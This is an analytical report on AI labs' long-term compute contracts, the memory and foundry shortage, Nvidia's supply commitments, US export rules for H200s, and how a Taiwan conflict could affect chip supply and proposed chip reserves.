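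Epoch AI tracks the construction using satellite images and permits. When it last checked, between February and April 2026, it found no working chips at Oracle's newer sites for OpenAI in New Mexico, Wisconsin, Michigan and Shackelford County, Texas. It expected Shackelford to have its first 310,000 H100-equivalents in January 2027, eighteen months after the announcement.

A site can fill quickly once its first building opens. Abilene had no working chips in June 2025, but it had the equivalent of 130,000 H100s in September, 250,000 in December and 510,000 the following May. Epoch AI expected it to reach a million by November 2026.

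A lab whose computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 each year will have almost four times as much in eighteen months. If it signs a contract today for capacity equal to a quarter of its current stock, to be delivered in eighteen months, that capacity will be only about 6% of its planned stock when it arrives. A contract therefore has to be very large to add a meaningful share of capacity, which partly explains the enormous sums.

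Anthropic got computing power much faster from SpaceX because the chips were already running. The two companies signed in May 2026, and Anthropic's capacity began to increase that month. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). The payments total nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Later agreements raised the total to as much as $120.5 billion.

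Some suppliers have promised far more than they have ever delivered. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found that the labs' largest commitments were 9.9 times the supplier's yearly revenue for Oracle, 2,057 times for SB Energy and 3,133 times for Nscale, a young cloud company. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI concluded in an August 2026 case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing power.

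The labs may also be unable to pay. Oracle's contract will cost OpenAI $60 billion a year from 2027, and OpenAI's annualized revenue in September 2026 was just under $50 billion. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% and Oracle's 6% when the Financial Times reported that revenue figure on 8 October, because it was lower than investors had thought. Investors evidently don't treat a take-or-pay contract as certain income when the buyer's revenue has to grow several times over to cover it.

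### Why the labs signed

The labs mostly explain these contracts by customer demand. In a funding announcement that its investor GIC also published, Anthropic spoke of growing demand for Claude and of expanding its computing power "at the pace our customers need", then listed its recent agreements with Amazon, Google, Broadcom and SpaceX. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained in October 2024 that a lack of computing power had delayed the company's products.

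Competition is another stated reason for these contracts. Anthropic told investors that "the market for compute is intensely competitive" and that its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also competitors who could "prioritize their own compute needs". It says it plans to lease data centres and chips from other partners, under a plan called Anthropic Direct, because it depends on those competitors.

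Price also matters, especially in OpenAI's chip deals. OpenAI can receive up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, as it reaches milestones for buying and installing AMD's chips, according to Quartz's *Tracking OpenAI's flurry of deals with Nvidia, Walmart, AMD, and more*. Quartz also notes that having a second supplier strengthens OpenAI's position in talks with Nvidia.

OpenAI and Anthropic both mention a supply disruption as a business risk, but neither gives it as a reason for signing. OpenAI warned investors of "severe disruptions" to its supply chain if a regional conflict affected TSMC, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*. A spokesperson called the document a standard legal disclosure and said it had contained similar language for years. *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct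 leasing at the center* (Chen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes its capacity as dependent on a few chip and memory suppliers, most of them in East Asia. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors, so the warnings are weak evidence of what their executives worry about.

Forkast describes Anthropic's use of several suppliers as designed so that no single geopolitical failure could stop the company from serving its users, but gives no statement from Anthropic to support this. Having several suppliers protects Anthropic if one cloud company runs out of chips or one chip design has a fault. It would help much less in a conflict over Taiwan, because TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, whichever company designs them.

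The delivery dates also make fear of a disruption an unlikely motive. A buyer that expected a disruption would want its chips beforehand, as the Chinese companies did when they asked for a year's supply of H20s within months. Broadcom's chips for OpenAI will arrive between late 2026 and 2029, according to TrendForce (2025), and some of Anthropic's capacity will not start until 2031. The contracts therefore cover the labs' current plans rather than a stockpile beyond them, and any protection against a sudden loss of supply is a side effect.

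### Capacity running and capacity promised

OpenAI used 0.2 gigawatts of computing power at the end of 2023 and 0.6 gigawatts a year later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The three chip deals it announced in autumn 2025, with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, add up to 26 gigawatts, The Information reported.

Epoch AI's data on individual sites allow a rough estimate of how much computing power OpenAI and Anthropic used in the spring of 2026. OpenAI was the only listed user of two sites with a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents, and it shared three other sites, with a total of about a million, with Microsoft. Anthropic was the only listed user of four sites with a total of 1.35 million, and it shared two others with a total of about 670,000. Both labs probably used more, because Epoch AI's site data cover only about 44% of the world's AI computing power.

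Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and capital costs of $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. At the same computing power per gigawatt, OpenAI's 26 gigawatts would support about 16.5 million H100-equivalents, and more with newer chips. That is nearly ten times what OpenAI was using at the listed sites, even if all the shared capacity is counted as OpenAI's.

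The next table compares what Epoch AI found at seven large sites with what it expected them to have later. Epoch AI published these forecasts in June 2026, so some of the planned chips may be working by now.

| Site | Operator and user | Running at last check | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 510,000 (May 2026) | 1.0 million (November 2026) |
| Shackelford, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 0 (April 2026) | 310,000 (January 2027) |
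| Stargate UAE | G42, for OpenAI | 0 (November 2025) | 2.0 million (January 2028) |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 690,000 (March 2026) | 1.7 million (March 2028) |
| Ridgeland, Mississippi | Amazon, for Anthropic | 170,000 (May 2026) | 630,000 (September 2027) |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 760,000 (May 2026) | 1.0 million (October 2026) |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 0 (April 2026) | 3.7 million (January 2028) |

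About a fifth of the planned computing power was running. Meta's contracts are less than a tenth the size of the two labs' contracts, but it is on a par with them in this table because it builds and owns much of its capacity. Contract values are therefore a poor measure of how much computing power each company will have relative to the others.

### If chip production stopped

If factories in Taiwan had stopped in June 2026, the seven sites would have kept their 2.1 million H100-equivalents and received only the chips that were already finished or nearly finished. The contracts for the other 8.2 million would have been for chips that nobody could make.

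If a supply disruption kept a cloud company from delivering computing power, each side's obligations would depend on the contract's force majeure clause, which excuses a party that can't perform because of an event outside its control. Accounts of the labs' contracts describe cancellation rights but not force majeure terms. Such clauses commonly list wars, natural disasters and government orders, so a cloud company that received no chips because of a war would probably not be in breach.

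Anthropic can end its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a material breach and doesn't fix it. If a clause excuses a supplier's failure to deliver, Anthropic might have neither the chips nor the right to end the contract, although it normally wouldn't have to pay for capacity it never received. The Microsoft contract is more flexible because it lets Anthropic drop certain blocks of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

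Leases on buildings carry a different risk. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the data-centre company TeraWulf will provide Anthropic with about 401 megawatts in Kentucky in 2027 and 2028 under a twenty-year lease. If TeraWulf finished the site on time but Anthropic couldn't get chips, Anthropic might owe rent on an empty data centre. As Anthropic leases more of its capacity directly, it takes on risks that Amazon or Google would otherwise bear.

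Contract terms cannot make up for missing chips, so in a shortage it matters more how the remaining chips are divided. If a disruption of this kind reduces a seller's supply, the sales law of nearly every US state requires the seller to divide what it has fairly among its customers. This rule covers goods such as Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's customers are mostly cloud companies, which would decide how much of their share to pass on to the labs and would have a strong incentive to supply their own AI models first.

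AI labs may lose even computing power that is already running. SpaceX can end its May agreements with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, and after a halt in chip production it could use the chips itself or rent them out for much more. One of the two data centres in those agreements, Colossus 1, provides 280,000 of the 1.35 million H100-equivalents at sites where Epoch AI lists only Anthropic as the user. If Anthropic's computing power was growing 2.5-fold a year, Colossus 1 added about three months' worth of growth. Replacing it would take about three months at that rate, and far longer if new chips had stopped arriving.

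Amazon and Google would find it harder to take chips back, because their contracts with Anthropic run for years and neither side has disclosed a similar right to exit. Of these commitments, a long lease on working chips is the closest to a stockpile. It protects a lab less than owning the chips would, but much more than the leases held by the Chinese companies whose providers must stop serving them in February 2027.

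### The hoarding charge

Contracts this large could also be used to keep computing power away from rivals. When chips are scarce, a lab that reserves more of them benefits both from using them and from making competitors wait or pay more. The concentration of the contracts is some evidence for this concern, since two buyers hold 89% of the value that AIStockWire counts. But that figure covers only signed contracts, so it leaves out the chips that companies such as Google and Meta already own. A contract between OpenAI and Oracle can't take those chips away from them.

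The labs reply that they use all the computing power they get, and their accounts support this. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, out of revenue of $16.28 billion. No company would lightly leave such expensive computing power idle. At $2 per chip per hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, leaving 100,000 H100s idle would waste about $1.75 billion a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion and still judged that it would need more.

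High use doesn't rule out hoarding, though. Four-fifths of Anthropic's spending on computing went to research and development, and researchers can always find another experiment to run. A lab could keep every chip busy with work it values less than a rival would value the same chip. Nobody outside the labs can measure that difference in value. Holding back a competitor this way would be expensive, but the lab would get some research out of it.

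SpaceX's behaviour is better evidence, because it did have computing power to spare. It competes with Anthropic through its model Grok, and could have left the spare chips idle or given them to its researchers. Instead it rented them to Anthropic for $15 billion a year. When a competitor will pay that much, a company that hoards its chips gives up more than it is likely to gain.

The charge is more plausible for capacity that doesn't exist yet. A lab that can cancel part of a contract can reserve future data centres without committing to pay for all of them, and until it cancels, the supplier can't promise the space to anyone else. Anthropic has $218 billion of partly cancellable contracts, and OpenAI has at least $42.4 billion through contracts with the cloud company CoreWeave and the chip maker Cerebras. If labs later gave up large amounts of reserved capacity that smaller developers had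 been refused, that would suggest they had reserved more than they needed. With computing power scarce in late 2026, there is little sign so far of labs giving up capacity in this way.

### Chips without power

A shortage of electricity limits how many chips anyone can usefully stockpile. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a podcast interview in late 2025 that the company had chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in. Microsoft was short of finished buildings with power. If an H100 that cost $34,000 stays useful for frontier work for 3.9 years, it loses nearly $9,000 in value each year it sits unused.

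BTW Media describes data-centre capacity with a secured power supply as the main bottleneck for OpenAI's plans. That helps explain why the companies often state their deals in gigawatts rather than numbers of chips. They are reserving scarce space and power to run chips, and they can install the newest generation when the building is ready.

Anthropic would need roughly another half a gigawatt of power to expand the 1.35 million H100-equivalents at its own sites by a quarter, assuming the same ratio of power to computing as at New Carlisle. According to Epoch AI, developers have taken the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years, but a lab that began building only when a disruption looked likely would still get its chips long before it had anywhere to run them. SpaceX's spare capacity offered a way around that delay in 2026, but to only one tenant at a time.

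Long-term contracts can help in a supply disruption even though they secure few chips in advance. Construction of buildings and power connections could continue during a halt in chip production, at least where the owners could still pay for it. When the chip factories reopened, a lab with half-empty data centres could install new chips as fast as they arrived, without having to wait for construction.

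## Advance orders for memory and foundry capacity

Chip makers and AI companies also reserve memory, wafers and packaging years ahead. Such an order may persuade a factory owner to expand, or it may only move the buyer ahead of other customers.

### OpenAI's 900,000 wafers

In October 2025 OpenAI signed agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix. The two companies held about 70% of the market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Samsung, SK Hynix set to supply chips to OpenAI’s Stargate project* (2025). HBM is made from stacked DRAM dies. OpenAI (2025) announced that both companies planned to expand production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month", where a wafer start is a blank wafer entering the production line. Tom's Hardware estimated that this might be around 40% of the world's DRAM output, which would be more than half of what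 the two companies made.

The agreements were letters of intent that didn't commit OpenAI to buying that much, and the announcement gave no price or delivery dates. TrendForce describes the 900,000 as Samsung's estimate of what OpenAI's demand could eventually reach. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) calls it "a production target, not a binding order".

The letters don't seem to have settled OpenAI's memory supply. Samsung is reportedly supplying HBM for OpenAI's first custom chip, according to TrendForce. But Sam Altman returned to South Korea at the end of October 2026, and Jie lists getting enough memory as one of OpenAI's two main challenges there. By then Samsung had sold all the HBM it expected to make in 2027. Neither company announced a new memory deal after the visit, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*.

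The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* argues that the letters disrupted the memory market even though they were not binding. DRAM prices did jump that autumn, but other customers were rushing to order at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the rise OpenAI caused. The article also said in spring 2026 that the demand behind the letters was unravelling, because OpenAI and Oracle had dropped a planned expansion at Abilene. The shortage got worse anyway, so memory makers evidently had plenty of other buyers.

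### The memory shortage

Grunewald and Akula cite an estimate that DRAM costs rose by 50% in the last quarter of 2025, largely because memory makers had moved production from ordinary DRAM to HBM. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that this shift was limiting the supply of general-purpose memory and that the company had sold nearly all its output through 2026, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025).

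Han (2026) reported in *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* that contract prices rose substantially in each of the next two quarters and that the shortage spread to almost all kinds of memory. The increases then slowed. TrendForce forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would rise another 10 to 15% in the last quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

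Counterpoint has the best evidence on whether all this demand produced more memory. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports its finding that worldwide DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4%. Makers earned about four and a half times as much for each unit of memory. Part of that increase reflects a shift to more expensive products. The 4% also understates how much more work the factories did for AI, because HBM takes more factory capacity per unit than ordinary DRAM. Even so, customers' spending in the first year mostly raised prices.

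Memory makers mainly switched products, while the companies that couldn't get memory cut back. Nvidia reportedly cancelled its new gaming chips for 2026 and was expected to reduce output of some existing ones by as much as 30 to 40%, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. American PC makers began looking to CXMT and other Chinese suppliers. Chinese AI chip makers had stockpiles of Samsung HBM, which partly protected them from the shortage.

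Buyers without long-term contracts may fare worst. In *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, Han (2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to fall by 30 to 50% for two to three quarters. The forecast probably refers to the supply left after contract customers take their share, since SK Hynix expects total production to grow in 2027.

### Orders placed for fear of missing out

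In October 2025, SK Hynix said a growing number of customers were rushing to order the next year's memory and asking for long-term contracts, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. A year later, customers were requesting more than twice as much HBM as the company could supply, according to Jie. Some customers may have requested more than they needed.

Suppose ten buyers each need 10 units of memory a month, but the makers have only 80 units, which they divide in proportion to orders. If everyone orders 10, each gets 8. A buyer that orders 12.5 while the others still order 10 gets nearly 9.8. If all ten buyers order 12.5, each gets 8 again, but orders now total 125 and the shortage looks like 45 units instead of 20. Buyers can also place the same order with two makers and cancel one when the other delivers.

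A maker that expanded to 125 units would have a fifth of its capacity idle once buyers went back to ordering what they need. Orders would fall further for a few months while buyers used up any surplus. 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 곽노정 "최대 실적보다 중요한 건 사업 구조 변화"*, describes how memory makers repeatedly expanded to meet rising demand, produced too much and saw prices collapse.

SK Hynix now tries to filter out inflated orders by requiring deposits in its long-term contracts. The deposits are meant to turn purchase plans into real orders and shipments, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. A customer that orders twice what it needs would tie up twice the deposit. Contract prices move with the market within an agreed range.

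Signed contracts cover only part of the capacity that SK Hynix describes as sold out. Fourteen major customers have signed for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). The company says its output is effectively sold out through 2029, but that includes volumes customers are still negotiating. It considers those very likely to become orders, though customers can still walk away.

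Customers' design changes suggest that much of the demand is real. Some have asked for HBM with eight layers instead of twelve, because fewer layers per stack means more stacks, and they would rather have more AI chips than more memory in each chip. A company that had only padded its orders would have little reason to redesign its product around the shortage.

### When new memory factories will deliver

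| Maker | Output already sold | New capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | All HBM for 2027 | HBM capacity up by nearly 50% by the end of 2026 |
| SK Hynix | Over half of all capacity for 2027 and 2028 under contract | One new factory at full capacity by the end of 2026; another, at Yongin, starting up in 2027 |
| Micron | All HBM for 2026 | New HBM factory in 2027 at the earliest |

Samsung's expansion would bring it to around 250,000 HBM wafers a month, according to IFP. That is a large increase for one company, but the new total would be little more than a quarter of the 900,000 DRAM wafers in OpenAI's announcement.

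SK Hynix expects the industry's DRAM supply to grow by about a quarter in 2027, while the big cloud companies' capital spending grows by more than 60%, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. The company expects the shortage to last through 2030. Amir (2026), in *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028*, reports a shorter forecast from Samsung. Both companies benefit when customers believe memory will stay scarce, which is a reason to treat the later date with some caution.

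Long-term orders seem to have increased investment. S&P Global (2026) reported in August that SK Hynix was raising its spending plans, partly to support long-term commitments to customers, and that the company expects to spend significantly more again in 2027. 권 and 박 report that SK Hynix is bringing forward construction of its factory buildings, but opening the clean rooms in stages and installing machines only as demand requires. An empty building shortens the wait for new memory if demand holds up, and costs far less than a fully equipped factory if it doesn't.

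SK Hynix's contracts usually run for five years. If a new memory factory takes two to three years to build, as TSMC says its own factories do, a contract signed at the start of construction would guarantee sales for only the first two or three years of production. After that, the maker would still risk being unable to sell its output, which helps explain why contracts this large haven't led to faster expansion.

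### Nvidia's place in the queue

Nvidia has reserved more than any other company discussed here. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) puts its combined commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Memory commitments were $160 billion in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. If the $279 billion includes them, they made up about 57% of it.

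Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter and a gross margin of 74.8%, so the goods it sold cost about $29 billion. At that rate, its $390 billion in commitments would cover 40 months of supplies. If Nvidia's costs doubled every year, as its revenue just has, they would cover about 21 months. The commitments therefore go only modestly beyond what a company growing this fast would need to order anyway, given lead times of a year or more.

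The advance orders are also much larger than the $21.4 billion of inventory that Nvidia held in January 2026. If production suddenly halted, Nvidia would have whatever inventory it held at the time and a large volume of unfilled orders.

An advance payment secures capacity because TSMC and the memory makers decide well ahead how to divide their production. A customer that pays a deposit, or places an order it can't cancel, lowers the supplier's risk and gets a share of the wafers or packaging. Nvidia booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers of CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging, for 2026, which IFP says is more than half of TSMC's projected CoWoS output. Late in 2025, TSMC reportedly couldn't give Google all the packaging it had requested through Broadcom. Some customers were reportedly offering double the normal price for TSMC's most advanced wafers.

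A reservation also lets the buyer decide later what to make, at least where several of its chips use the same inputs. In March 2026 Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity from the H200 to its new Vera Rubin chips while it waited for Beijing to allow imports.

Nvidia could lose money if demand falls after it has committed to purchases. Its $4.5 billion charge for the H20 covered one product in one country, and its commitments are now more than 80 times that amount.

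### Why TSMC didn't build sooner

In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that TSMC's caution is the main constraint on AI. TSMC's capital spending jumped in 2021, then stayed roughly flat for several years, with slight declines in 2023 and 2024, just as ChatGPT set off a surge in demand. Since a factory takes two to three years to build, Thompson attributes the 2026 shortage to the lack of spending growth in those years.

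Thompson considers TSMC's behaviour rational. Nearly all of a foundry's costs come from building and equipping its factories, so costs barely fall when it loses customers. Building too much could bring TSMC years of losses, while building too little mostly hurts Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which lose sales they could have made with more chips. He thinks pleading with TSMC won't change its behaviour, because customers would be asking it to take on a risk it has already declined. He thinks only competition would, so he wants TSMC's customers to give Samsung or Intel enough business to become real rivals.

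TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has described the same worry. Asked in January 2026 whether AI demand was real, he said, "I'm also very nervous about it," and warned that careless investment would be "a big disaster". He had spent three to four months talking to TSMC's customers and their customers. He also looked at whether there would be enough power, racks and cooling for the chips. Checking this infrastructure is a sensible way to detect duplicate orders, because a company that has secured electricity for a data centre probably intends to fill it.

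TSMC spent $41 billion on capital investment in 2025, 37% more than in 2024, and in January 2026 it planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year. Wei said the planned spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. He expected capacity to increase significantly in 2028 and 2029.

Until then, much of the growth in AI chips has to come from manufacturing capacity now used for other products. SemiAnalysis estimates, according to IFP, that AI will use about 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. If TSMC's total output of these wafers stayed the same, that shift would give AI chips 43% more of them and leave far fewer for companies such as Apple and Qualcomm.

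The memory market casts doubt on Thompson's remedy. Memory already has three large competitors, and SK Hynix earned an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter of 2026, yet the shortage there is at least as bad. Competition may still help, since the three memory makers may all be holding back because they remember the same slumps. But their experience suggests that rivals that fear overcapacity can be nearly as cautious as a monopolist.

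Another remedy is for customers to take on more of the risk themselves. Deposits and binding orders can persuade a chipmaker to expand when requests can't, because the chipmaker keeps some of the money if demand disappears. Evidence from SK Hynix indicates that such contracts bring forward some investment. The link is less clear for TSMC, because its higher spending followed both Wei's own enquiries and large reservations by Nvidia and others.

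### A test case in the H200 rule

According to IFP, BIS's January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China requires an exporter to certify that a sale will not delay orders from customers in the United States for any of the exporter's advanced chips, and that it will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users. The rule includes no method for checking either claim.

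IFP finds only weak evidence that selling existing H200s would hurt American buyers. Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock in late 2025 and sold just 23,000 H100s and H200s outside China in the last quarter of that year, down from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024. But the typical H200 rental price rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025. Cloud companies were evidently using the H200s they had but didn't want to buy more, perhaps because they were saving their limited power for newer chips.

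Nvidia was reportedly offering H200s to Chinese customers for about $27,000 each, compared with $30,000 to $34,000 on American online markets. IFP counts the export as a diversion if even one American customer would have bought at the lower price. Large customers may already get better prices, so IFP wants BIS to ask for Nvidia's private order and pricing data.

IFP considers the evidence strong for newly made H200s. The H200 competes with better chips for memory, wafers and packaging, all of which were scarce. American customers were waiting for the better chips. Nvidia's switch from H200s to Vera Rubin in March is the most direct evidence, because it shows the company choosing between the two.

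IFP uses the memory in each chip to estimate how much computing power American customers lose when China orders H200s. An H200 needs six stacks of HBM and Nvidia's newer B200 needs eight of the same kind, so 100,000 H200s use as much memory as 75,000 B200s. Since a B200 is much faster, American customers lose about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains from each H200. By this estimate, early orders reduce the world's total computing power.

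Nvidia made about 250,000 new H200s between January and early March 2026. By IFP's method, making them could have displaced up to 187,500 B200s, or about 425,000 H100-equivalents, which is roughly eight days' growth in the world's computing power. If those H200s are among the 600,000 Nvidia chips reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, nobody has yet gained anything in return for the displaced B200s.

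IFP presents these figures as upper limits, based on the assumptions that memory makers can't produce any more of the right stacks and that memory, rather than wafers or packaging, limits B200 output. The two chips don't use exactly the same type of packaging, and suppliers plan production well ahead, so a short run of H200s may displace fewer B200s than the memory count implies.

Read literally, the rule would forbid almost any new production for China while American customers are waiting for chips. Yet by May 2026 the government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Nvidia's large existing stock could explain the approvals. The company had about 950,000 H200s, including the new ones, and IFP estimates that a separate limit in the rule would allow exports of 787,500 to a million.

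IFP's method treats factory capacity as fixed, which is reasonable for 2026. Over a longer period, additional orders could pay for more factories, which would reduce the loss to other buyers. Chinese orders for H200s are unlikely to have that effect, because no supplier would want to build a factory to fill orders that either government can stop from being delivered.

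## Preparing for a conflict over Taiwan

Companies that order chips from Nvidia or TSMC are relying on Taiwan to keep making and exporting them. The island produces roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to a summary of a press investigation on SemiWiki, an industry forum. China claims Taiwan, and Xi Jinping has ordered the Chinese military to be ready to invade by 2027, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (2025), though this does not mean that China has decided to attack. A blockade or war would cut off American and Chinese companies at the same time, whereas an export ban affects buyers in one country.

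### What would stop

A blockade could halt TSMC's factories without damaging them. Taiwan gets 30 to 40% of its electricity from natural gas, which arrives by ship, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). TSMC used about 8% of the island's electricity in 2024, so the government could keep the factories running for a time by cutting power to other customers. But the factories would still need imported gases, chemicals and machine parts.

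A war could end production for much longer. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists ways this could happen. Either side could sabotage the factories or hit them by accident, engineers could refuse to work for an occupier, and someone abroad could remotely disable the software that the machines need. *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* (McCallion, 2022) argues that China couldn't simply capture the factories and use them, because an invasion would cut it off from vital inputs that the United States and its allies control.

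### What would remain

Chips already installed outside Taiwan would keep working, and buyers would receive any that had left before the shock, but that supply would not last long. Nvidia's finished goods in January 2026, worth $8.8 billion at cost, would cover about four weeks of sales at the rate of the quarter to October, though its inventory has probably grown since. TSMC had 87 days of inventory at the end of June, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), but much of that is presumably unfinished wafers inside the factories that would stop.

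TSMC's plant in Arizona makes dies for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in volume, but it can't turn them into finished chips. All of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity for AI chips is in Taiwan, and the company sends every die it makes in the United States there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (2026). The first Arizona-made dies for Nvidia's newer GB300 were also on their way to Taiwan in July, according to Saleem's *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (2026).

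Several companies are working to add the missing steps in the United States. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S.* (2026) reports one agreement to expand packaging there. The table combines dates from Tom's Hardware, Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), and Wallstreetcn's account of TSMC's October earnings call.

| American site | What it makes | Status or expected start |
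|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first factory | 4-nanometre dies, including Blackwell | Producing |
| TSMC Arizona, second factory | 3-nanometre dies | Installing machines; production in the third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third factory | Advanced dies | Machines arrive from September 2027 |
| Intel Fab 52, Arizona | Dies on Intel's 18A process | Producing |
| Amkor, Arizona | Advanced packaging | Early 2028 |
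| SK Hynix, Indiana | HBM packaging | Second half of 2028 |
| TSMC Arizona, packaging | Advanced packaging | Before 2029 |

If chip production and packaging in Taiwan stopped in 2027, dies made in Arizona would pile up until a plant opened that could package them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) might pile up too, because SK Hynix and Samsung make it in South Korea and Micron makes some of its own in Japan. Memory and packaging are both scarce now, but after a halt in Taiwan, packaging would be far scarcer than memory.

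Intel could in principle replace many of the lost dies. Its Arizona factory can start more than 10,000 wafers a week. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume 50 H100-sized dies per wafer, and at that rate 10,000 wafers a week would yield 26 million dies a year. Nvidia's B200 contains two such dies, so this would be enough for 13 million B200s. Together they would have more computing power than all the chips Epoch AI estimates Nvidia will make in 2026.

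In practice Intel would make far fewer chips for a year or more. It uses the factory for its own processors and doesn't expect a normal share of usable dies until early 2027. Nvidia would also have to redesign its chips for a different manufacturing process. Intel packages its own chips in New Mexico, and Google has reportedly booked it to package more than 3 million AI chips in 2028, so Intel could become the main American alternative to TSMC for both making and packaging chips. Samsung also makes chips for other companies, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect that no foundry would have free capacity if production in Taiwan halted, because every TSMC customer would want it at the same time.

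### Is anyone stockpiling for this?

There is little public evidence that anyone is buying AI chips to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. US officials told executives from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and other companies in classified briefings that a blockade or invasion could cripple chip supplies, according to SemiWiki's summary. Years of warnings and subsidies moved little production, TechSpot reports, so the government turned to tariffs, equity stakes and direct demands on executives. These measures push companies to move factories to the United States rather than to stockpile chips.

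AI companies seldom publish their inventory policies, so some may be buying extra chips quietly. The public figures have other explanations. TSMC's inventory grew by seven days in the second quarter of 2026, but the company attributed this mainly to the start of its 2-nanometre process. Nvidia's $390 billion in supply commitments are for goods that suppliers have not yet delivered, many of them from Taiwan.

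South Korea's government came closest to announcing a stockpile. In February 2025 it said it would secure 10,000 high-performance chips within the year, which Fortune (2025) compared to reserves of fuel and food. The acting president, Choi Sang-mok, said the purpose was to keep up with other countries in AI. The government was buying computing power to use, and any protection against a war was incidental. Ten thousand H100s would also be less than a tenth of a percent of the world's computing stock.

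The large, publicly known stocks of idle chips accumulated by accident. Microsoft lacked powered buildings for some of its chips, and about 600,000 Nvidia chips are reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

### Proposals for a government reserve

American proposals for a chip reserve began with ordinary semiconductors. SAFE's *Taking Stock of Semiconductors*, by Jeb Nadaner and a co-author, called for a stockpile of every type of chip, from obsolete to the most advanced. The article, which also ran in The National Interest, pointed to existing US reserves of oil, medical equipment, minerals and helium.

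A 2023 report from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, argued that American industry uses too many different chips for them to be stockpiled like oil. It suggested studying a smaller "smart" stockpile that government and industry could run together, and having the Defense Department buy chips for critical weapons years in advance. *An "Open Foundational" Chip Design Standard and Buyers' Group* (Newkirk, 2025) proposed creating a reserve through a common chip design and a group of buyers. If many products could use the same chip, the reserve would need fewer types.

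A stockpile of AI chips can consist mostly of a few models, because those models provide most of the world's AI computing power. But AI chips lose value much faster than weapons parts. A missile may need exactly the same chip for twenty years, so an old one in storage is still the right part.

The proposal closest to an AI chip reserve comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, which called in August 2026 for a Strategic Compute Reserve for the Department of War (SCSP 2026). During the first 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, the military used an AI system called Maven to find and rank targets. Daily token use rose about 45-fold, to a peak of 20 billion. To meet a surge like that, a military needs chips already running in a secure data centre, or the right to take over someone else's, because chips in storage take months to get running.

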